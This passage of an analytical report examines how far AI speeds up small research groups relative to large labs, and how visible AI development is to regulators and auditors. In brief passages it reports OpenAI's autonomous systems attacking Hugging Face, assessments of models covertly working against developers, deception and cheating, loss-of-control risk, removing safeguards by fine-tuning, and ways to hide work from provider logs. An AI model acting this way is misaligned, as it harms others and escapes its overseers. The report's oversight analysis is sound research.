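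Little of this applies directly to small groups. At Fable 5.2's price, 100 billion output tokens would cost $4 million, and a team of six could not use that much data anyway. But the small projects s1 and *OpenThoughts-Agent* used only 1,000 and 100,000 examples, both fewer than the number of exchanges Lambert considers negligible for DeepSeek. That was enough because a university team can be satisfied with doubling the score of an old 32-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek needs to improve a model that is already close to the frontier.

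Using closed models as teachers also carries legal and practical risks. Stanford limited Alpaca to non-commercial academic use partly because OpenAI's terms already barred developing competing models. Academics worried about such terms for some time, though Lambert knows of no action against smaller developers. More recently, Anthropic has redirected Fable 5 requests to a weaker model when it suspects distillation. Open-weight teachers avoid most of these problems, and the GLM results suggest that groups lose little by using them.

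### A fast route to a known level

With generated data, a small group can quickly and cheaply bring a model close to its teacher's level in chosen skills. Fine-tuning alone closed 70% of the gap between s1's base model and Gemini on AIME, and letting the model reason longer raised this to 90%. SERA closed about 70% of the gap to its teacher, GLM-4.6, on SWE-bench Verified. With the weaker GLM-4.5-Air as teacher, it closed 85% of the gap to that model, though the resulting student was slightly worse than the one trained on GLM-4.6 data.

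Outperforming the teacher is much harder. Shen and colleagues came closest by training students on 8,000 trajectories from a single software project, for $1,300. On two projects the students scored one to two points above their teacher, which is within the normal variation between runs, and on a third they scored lower. The team expects that further progress may require reinforcement learning where no stronger teacher exists.

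Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved an 8-billion-parameter model much more when the model was first fine-tuned on a teacher's trajectories. Before either kind of training, the model averaged 2.7% on three tests of coding agents. Reinforcement learning alone raised this only to 3.6%, because an agent that almost never succeeds has few successes to learn from. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 15.1%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 21.7%. That reinforcement learning stage took 24 A100 chips about 46 hours, or 1,100 chip-hours, which a small group could afford for a model of this size. The team lacked the computing power to try reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model.

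Lambert expects generated data to account for a shrinking share of final performance as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks it is most useful when developers start training a model in a new field, such as research-level physics, where US labs have been far ahead. Even then, the first round of fine-tuning is only the start of a long process.

A student model can be useful for a small group's research without being the best in the world. Taori and colleagues built Alpaca to give academics a capable model they could study and modify, and a good student serves the same purpose today. This can speed up work on how models learn or how to make them safer. But there is little evidence that it advances the state of the art. s1 solved 17 AIME problems when o1 solved about 22, and SERA's general coding model performed worse than its teacher.

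A student can overtake an older teacher if its developer also improves other parts of the training. Lambert believes this is how Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Claude Opus. But large labs can use teachers they have not released, while small groups have to use public models.

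## How limited computing power affects the speed-up

Coding agents, experiment loops and generated data all reduce the example group's labour. But the group still has to test its ideas on the same eight H100 chips, so its research speeds up less than its coding does. The size of this gap depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Amdahl's formula, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

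speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a project takes the example group 20 days, ten for coding and analysis and ten waiting for training runs, so p is 0.5. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 11 days, a speed-up of about 1.8. If AI made the coding and analysis 100 times faster, the speed-up would be 1.98, and it can never exceed 2 while the training runs take ten days.

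The share p matters more than the speed s. With s still at 10, a project of mostly short fine-tuning runs, where people's work takes 80% of the time, speeds up 3.6 times, while one that spends 80% of its time on long training runs speeds up only 1.2 times. Small groups that use AI therefore have a reason to choose projects with small experiments.

Researchers can start a second project during a training run, which helps until the server is full. Eight chips provide about 5,800 chip-hours a month, so if every project needs 1,000, the group can complete at most 5.8 projects a month. If its staff could previously manage only two, the group would almost triple its output before running out of chip-hours. Starting more projects would gain it nothing if the server was already busy day and night.

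A small group with limited computing power could still gain by choosing its experiments better, as the best models did in TasteVal. Amdahl's formula leaves out this gain because it treats the training time as fixed.

### When labour can replace chips

Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it like this:

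F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas model that Kwa used.

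Take equal weights (γ = 0.5), keep compute at 1, and let AI raise research labour from 1 to 10.

- If σ = 2, F rises from 1 to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.
- If σ = 0.5, F rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8.

With 100 times the labour, F would be about 30 in the first case but still only 1.98 in the second. The result for σ = 0.5 matches the Amdahl example because the two formulas are the same at that value.

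The elasticity also determines whether AI makes a shortage of chips a bigger or smaller handicap. If labour and compute are complements (σ = 0.5), the handicap grows, because doubling the group's compute raises F by 33% before AI arrives and by 83% once labour has grown tenfold. If they are substitutes (σ = 2), it shrinks, with the gain from doubling compute falling from 46% to 21%.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

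Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI could cause an explosion of progress without more chips, but their estimate is also relevant to small groups. They compared each firm's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. For example, if labour doubles in price relative to compute and a firm responds by quadrupling its compute per employee, σ is 2.

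Using raw compute, they found σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run:

E = x × (research compute / compute used to train frontier models)

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

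The two versions disagree because chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, but frontier models grew even faster. Labs responded to cheaper chips by spending a larger share of their money on compute, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so by that measure labs spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because more researchers could not replace it.

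The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu's only source on how labs divide compute between research and training was a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They applied its ratio of one to three to every firm and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 rests on better data, but it too is uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one crosses that line. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Economists have not settled the question since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*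 (2026) lists experiment compute among several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it to future research.

The effect of limited computing power on a small group depends on whether its work requires near-frontier experiments, because the group can run practically none. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its much more speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as many. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the example group's server can perform roughly 10²³ operations a year. At that rate, training R1 would take about 40 years and training o1 about 400. Even an experiment at a thousandth of the scale of o1, a 2024 model, would occupy the server for about five months.

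The same server could train nanochat's 24-layer model about 400 times a month. A group that studies models of that size can run many experiments, and better coding and choices will speed up its work. Whether the results apply to frontier models depends on x.

### What small experiments can show

The researchers interviewed for Forethought's report disagreed about how much small experiments can achieve. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI provided 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply labour by 900. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, far less than the increase in labour.

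If labour and compute have equal weights in the production function and the pace of progress is proportional to F, these guesses imply a σ of about 0.5 for a twofold gain from 900 times the labour, and about 0.93 for a 20-fold gain. Labour and compute would then be complements, though less strongly than the near-frontier estimate implies. The calculation is rough because the researchers also allowed for compute to keep growing and for ideas to become harder to find.

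Forethought also asked how much faster experiments would go if the AI workers ran each one at the smallest useful scale. One researcher guessed 5% faster, another 15% to 20%, and a third ten times faster. A small group already runs everything at small scale, so it needs to know how many of its findings would hold up on a larger model. Like reinforcement learning from human feedback, generative adversarial networks came up in the interviews as a technique that may work only with more compute. In these, one network generates images and another tries to detect the fakes.

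Better labour can also save chip-hours without any extrapolation. The interviewees counted as bugs both coding errors and well-run experiments that answer misguided questions. Estimates of the gain from eliminating these bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Small groups have the same problem, and using a model to catch a badly framed experiment before it starts saves them the chip-hours for the whole run.

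Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed for the resource-intensive techniques doubled each year. Yet Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically, so many useful techniques must have been within reach of developers with modest resources. A small group can still hope to find some of these, though the most compute-intensive techniques become harder for it to develop each year.

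### How much compute explains

Comparing finished models also gives some indication of how much good ideas can achieve without large amounts of compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They examined how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, varied with its training compute, release period and developer.

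At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start. Over the same period, techniques that spread through the field made compute only about 7.5 times as effective.

Technique mattered far more below the frontier. Microsoft, the most efficient developer, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers.

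A small group with good ideas can therefore reach a given level of ability with far less computing power than the first developer used, while having little effect on the frontier. But the efficiency estimates include any benefit from training on a stronger model's output, which is not the developer's own discovery, and developers can tune small models for a test like MMLU-Pro. The data also end in March 2025, and the study's measure of training compute, based on model size and the amount of training text, does not capture reinforcement learning well.

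### Why better ideas and copying may not close the gap

Epoch AI examined whether developers with about a tenth of a leading lab's compute benefit more than the lab does from better ideas or from copying. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A developer with little compute could overtake the labs only through original ideas. A shortage of compute encourages efficient methods, and a developer with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But the labs can test more ideas, and they devote most of their compute to experiments. They also pay more, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice DeepSeek's by Epoch's estimate, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some innovations, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also help more at larger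 scales. Epoch therefore expects the labs to find new methods at least as fast as rivals with less compute.

Copying an existing model is faster than inventing a new one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers had their own reasoning models within months, and some used several times less compute. Knowing that a result is possible makes it much easier to justify the effort of reproducing it.

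But a developer copying a new method might need three months to train a model with it, even if it understood the method on the day of its release, and the labs would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them most of the cost of experiments. Labs can also copy published work from smaller developers. Epoch doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. It considers distillation more helpful, but doubts that it would be enough either.

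A small group's disadvantage is thousands of times larger. Epoch expects the leading labs to have data centres with millions of chips soon. A single data centre with one million chips like the example group's would have 125,000 times as many as that group, and more than 3,000 times as many as even a group with 300 chips. Methods that make compute a few times more effective do not narrow this gap much, and the labs can use most of them too.

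Copying can still be very valuable to a group that is not trying to train the best general model. A group that reproduces a published method in a week gets the benefit of months of experiments it could never have run itself. This improves the group's own work but does not bring it much closer to the labs.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the labs' advantage in compute will matter less over time. "Meek" models are those trained with limited budgets. The argument starts from the diminishing returns to compute in pretraining. Scaling laws, which relate a model's training loss to its compute, commonly have this form:

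loss = floor + a / C^b

C is training compute, a and b are constants, and the floor is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, because text is not fully predictable. If b is 0.15 and the larger of two developers has ten times the compute of the smaller, its loss above the floor is 29% lower. If both multiply their compute by 1,000, the larger developer still has ten times as much, but the difference in loss shrinks to about a third of what it was. The larger developer cannot go below the floor, so its lead can never exceed the smaller developer's distance from the floor. This maximum lead keeps shrinking as long as the smaller developer's compute keeps growing, even if the larger developer's compute grows exponentially faster.

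The formal result assumes that developers train models to predict the next token in text from a fixed distribution, meaning that the kind of text does not change as models improve. It also assumes that differences in loss correspond to differences in abilities that people care about. Gundlach and colleagues defend the second assumption with benchmark data and theoretical models of performance.

Neither assumption fits current AI development very well. In reinforcement learning, labs can keep adding harder tasks as models improve, so the distribution of tasks isn't fixed. Small differences in error rates can also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

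Whether models converge also depends on the measure. Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so scores on any one test eventually converge. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69% on MMLU-Pro, and the next tenfold increase takes it only to 83%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also finds diminishing returns to the computing power a model uses while answering, including on METR's time horizon, a measure with no upper limit. The paper compares models with equal training compute working on a single task, so its finding does not cover a lab that has a better model and can also run thousands of copies.

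There is little sign so far that open models are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag of about four months had widened slightly since October 2025. If open models did catch up, outsiders would have models nearly as good as the labs' own, but small groups would still face their main constraint, which is having far fewer chips for experiments.

### How much AI speeds up the labs

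Some labs now publish estimates of how much AI has sped up their own research. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

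*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's risk threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress due to automated research. Anthropic plans to have several further safety measures in place by the time its models reach it. The company therefore had a reason to prefer an estimate below a factor of 2, though it may also have had a commercial reason to advertise a high one.

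METR's outside estimate is higher. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

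METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Under the 1.9 estimate, that implies AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, which would be consistent with Anthropic's public statement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Still, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

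METR took no payment, but it relied on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The redactions leave outsiders less to check or copy.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic also estimates Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and neither measures speed. If the work Claude led had taken 26% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but supervising the work Claude leads takes people time.

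There is less evidence about other labs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. That is a large change in what people build, but it is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's models improve.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that they would need to be about 40 times faster, ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up labour 40-fold would much more than double progress, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. In the production function with equal weights, Anthropic's figure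 implies a σ of about 0.5 and Redwood's about 0.75. Both values imply that labour and compute are complements, but unlimited labour could at most double the pace at σ = 0.5, compared with an eightfold increase at 0.75.

The labs may also get more help from AI than outsiders do. Anthropic tests its models on research problems that its staff have already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. The unreleased Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, diagnosed 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Labs can also afford to run many more copies of their models. In April, Epoch judged that this had a noticeable effect on competition at most, but expected the effect to grow over the next few years.

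### Absolute and relative gains for the example group

The table combines these considerations, assuming that AI triples the example group's research labour, roughly what the median respondent in METR's survey reported, and that the group keeps its eight chips. Labour and compute have equal weights and are treated first as complements (σ = 0.5) and then as substitutes (σ = 2). Each speed-up compares research effort with its level before AI. The relative position is the group's speed-up divided by the lab's, so a value below 1 means that the group falls further behind.

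| What changes at the lab | Group's speed-up | Lab's speed-up | Group's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour ×3, same chips | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Labour ×2, same chips | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.3 / 1.5 | 1.13 / 1.28 |
| Labour ×6, same chips | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 0.88 / 0.63 |
| Labour ×2, three times the compute | 1.5 / 1.9 | 2.4 / 2.5 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Labour ×3, three times the compute | 1.5 / 1.9 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
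| Labour ×6, three times the compute | 1.5 / 1.9 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 0.38 / 0.43 |

The group gains on the lab only if AI helps the lab's researchers less than the group's and the lab adds no chips. Kwa estimates that a lab's computing power triples every year, so the last three rows of the table are more realistic after one year. In the table's model, tripling compute without any help from AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 or 1.9, compared with Kwa's estimate of 1.6.

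The table assumes that labour and compute are initially equally scarce at the lab and in the group. A lab has far more chips per researcher, but its experiments are also far larger, so it is unclear which side could benefit more from extra labour. The results measure research effort rather than discoveries, and each discovery may take more effort than the last.

The group's own speed-up is the same in every row. It matters most for goals that do not depend on being first, such as answering a scientific question or building a model with a particular ability. A group that does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much research reaches such a goal sooner, even as the labs pull further ahead.

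## Whether AI development becomes harder to watch

Visibility is how well governments, auditors and the public can tell who is developing which AI capabilities. The argument that access to frontier models reduces it has three steps:

1. Oversight now rests on a few large developers, which outsiders can identify by their chips, spending and published reports.
2. Access to strong models lets other groups do dangerous work with fewer chips, less money and no published reports.
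3. Dangerous work could therefore move out of sight.

Nobody watched small groups closely in the past. In 2020, for example, no regulator knew what a professor with eight chips was training, and it seldom mattered. The worry is that projects just as small and unobserved could now have serious consequences.

### Legal thresholds

Several laws single out large developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties include describing how they manage catastrophic risks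 from using their models internally, as Chan and colleagues note. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

The table shows how long a small group would need to reach each threshold, at the speed assumed earlier for an H100.

| Law | Training operations | Annual revenue | Time with 8 chips | Time with 300 chips |
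|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | No threshold | 100 years | 2.7 years |
| California | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for the heaviest duties | 1,000 years | 27 years |
| New York | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1,000 years | 27 years |

The EU also has a lower limit. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a language model trained with more than about 10²³ operations generally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it. The example group's server performs about that many operations in a year, but the Act exempts models that a group develops and uses only for scientific research. Under the same guidelines, a group that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuning on that scale would occupy the server for over 30 years.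 The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to learn of the model first.

These laws therefore cover almost no small groups, as legislators intended. Even the large developers are only partly visible. Chan and colleagues report that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computation they used in pretraining, though the EU's law requires some disclosure.

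The companies' safety frameworks rely more on capability than on size, but they too focus on what happens inside the company. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. If OpenAI sells the model, its customers get a similar assistant, but the threshold is defined by the effect on OpenAI's staff, so it is a poor guide to how much the customers speed up.

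### Whether distillation and heavy use weaken a compute threshold

A compute threshold works only if computation is a good guide to what a model can do. If better methods let developers reach a given ability with k times less computation, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations exempts models that would once have needed up to k × 10²⁵. In the data Mertens and colleagues analysed, techniques that spread through the field gave a k of about 7.5 in two and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's output reduces the computation needed several-fold. These two effects overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total reduction.

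Thresholds based on training computation may miss some capable models. DeepSeek-R1 did at least as well as OpenAI's o1 on the AIME mathematics competition, but Epoch's estimates of their training computation would put R1 below the EU's threshold and o1 above it. The estimate for o1 is speculative.

The EU's law tries to account for distillation by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data. This makes little difference, since the 5,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used to create its fine-tuning data come to less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Fine-tuning *s1* took about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that covered frontier models and also models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. That would have applied to some mid-sized developers, but the example group is unlikely to reach $5 million, which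 would rent its server for 20 years.

None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses after release. A company could run thousands of copies of an open-weight model on AI research without training a model large enough to count. This gap matters mostly for organisations with a lot of money. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts AI companies' use of their own models at something like 10,000 times the computation available to ordinary users. The figure is informal, but a group with $10,000 a month for API access clearly has far less computation than these companies.

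Compute thresholds may become less useful in the long run. In a simulation by Gundlach and colleagues, a developer that multiplies its computing budget by 3.6 each year at first pulls ahead of one that spends $1,000, but the gap peaks after about five years and then narrows. Murray reports in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* that the researchers call the time before convergence a "governance window" in which regulators could develop stronger standards. They want future oversight to cover data, algorithms and safeguards as well as computation. Their argument depends on the convergence assumptions discussed earlier, which fit current development rather poorly. Broader oversight is still sensible, because falling training costs weaken a fixed threshold whether or not small developers catch up.

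### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, outside assessors have worked inside two of the large labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and described the aim as closing the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks, and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

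In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations with narrower tasks.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
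| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings to monitor and debug training |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

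In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors access like that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of this. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

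Even limited access of this kind can reveal things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before release, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this sort of work, but the example supports it. The incident also shows that a large, well-known developer can still be hard to watch.

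Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI will not find small groups working elsewhere. They might learn about them from the labs' records of customer use, but OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use.

### What a small group could do unobserved

Access makes some kinds of dangerous work possible at a small scale, but not others. Small groups still cannot train a new frontier model, even with coding agents and distillation.

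Altering an existing model is much easier. Tse and colleagues say a malicious user can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, then share the altered version widely. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a well-meaning group might publish a less safe model without noticing. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them. A small group can afford to do the same with a model of about 30 billion parameters, but that model is less capable.

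Their framework leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators' authority, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. But loss of control is the risk most closely tied to automated AI research, and limited evidence about it doesn't mean the risk is small.

A small group could also get more out of a model than its developer expected from testing. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Evaluators who test only the model may therefore miss capabilities that a group adds by building good software for its agents, though large labs can do the same with better models.

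Finally, a small group might discover a training method that a larger developer then uses on a frontier model. The discovery could go unnoticed, but putting the method to dangerous use would require many chips, so the larger developer would be easier to observe unless it also fell below the thresholds.

The second step of the argument therefore holds for altering and misusing existing models, but it is much weaker for creating new frontier capabilities, which is what compute thresholds are mainly meant to catch.

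### Logs, open weights and publication

Research becomes easier to watch in one respect when work that researchers once did in their heads moves to a provider's servers, because access through an API leaves a record. Suppose the example group runs 700 trials of an experiment loop with a closed model. Each request contains the agent's code and the results so far, so the provider's logs would show what the group tried, what worked and when. No law requires a small group to tell a government nearly as much. Chan and colleagues make a related point about automation in general: AI systems log their work extensively, and companies can monitor an agent continuously in a way that people would not accept for themselves.

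Anthropic has used these records to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, and to estimate the share of its traffic aimed at frontier model development. But customers can hide their activity, as the three companies allegedly did by using thousands of fraudulent accounts. If a group divided its work between two providers, each would see only part of it. Even without deception, a provider has a narrow view of what customers eventually do with its model, according to Tse and colleagues.

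The greater limitation is that the logs belong to the model provider, a private company that often competes with the customers it is watching. Governments, auditors and the public learn from the logs only what the provider chooses to disclose, which was Lambert's complaint about the distillation accusation.

Open-weight models leave no such trail, and their developers cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. If a hosting company runs the model, that company may keep records. A cloud provider that rents out chips knows who is paying for them and could check its customers. But a group with its own server does not need either. Using an open-weight model sets the group back about half a year of progress, a fairly small sacrifice if it wants privacy.

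Most small groups want their work to be seen. Academics' careers depend on publishing, and *SERA* and *OpenThoughts-Agent* released their data and methods as well as their results. Large developers publish much less, so if AI research shifted from large labs to universities, the public might well learn more about it. But publication comes after the work is finished, and it makes any dangerous method available to everyone. Start-ups have commercial reasons for secrecy, and a group planning something harmful would not publish at all.

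Dangerous work is therefore most likely to go unseen when a group runs open weights on its own hardware and doesn't publish. Groups could already work this way before AI could help with research, but better open models make them more productive, and none of the instruments based on size would detect their work.

### What large labs see first

The large labs also know more than anyone else about what AI will soon be able to do. They test models months before the public can use them, and they see what millions of customers ask for and where the models fail.

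Anthropic's recent acceleration is clearer when its unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models rule that out. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

Experts outside the lab had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the labs had publicly warned of it. Part of the labs' advantage may therefore be access to convincing evidence. Outsiders had heard the conclusion but could not check the data behind it, and they had reason to distrust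 companies that profit from excitement about AI.

Selling access to models does little to reduce this advantage, because the provider learns what all its customers are doing, while they learn only what the current public model can do. Fear of helping competitors can also leave the public less informed. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for this reason, as well as limiting its customers.

### Whether auditors and safety researchers can keep up

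Most auditors are small outside groups, so they too can work faster with AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Suppose data analysis would have taken half the time and AI made it four times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole assessment would be only 1.6 times faster, because interviews and negotiations over redactions would take as long as before.

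Lack of access to information probably limits auditors more than lack of labour does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, access that a faster coding agent would not have provided.

Auditors may also gain less from AI than the people they audit. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. TasteVal supports this because hiding the score roughly halved a model's efficiency. An agent can test hundreds of changes to a training script against a benchmark, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is concealing something. Kinniment and colleagues find that even capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

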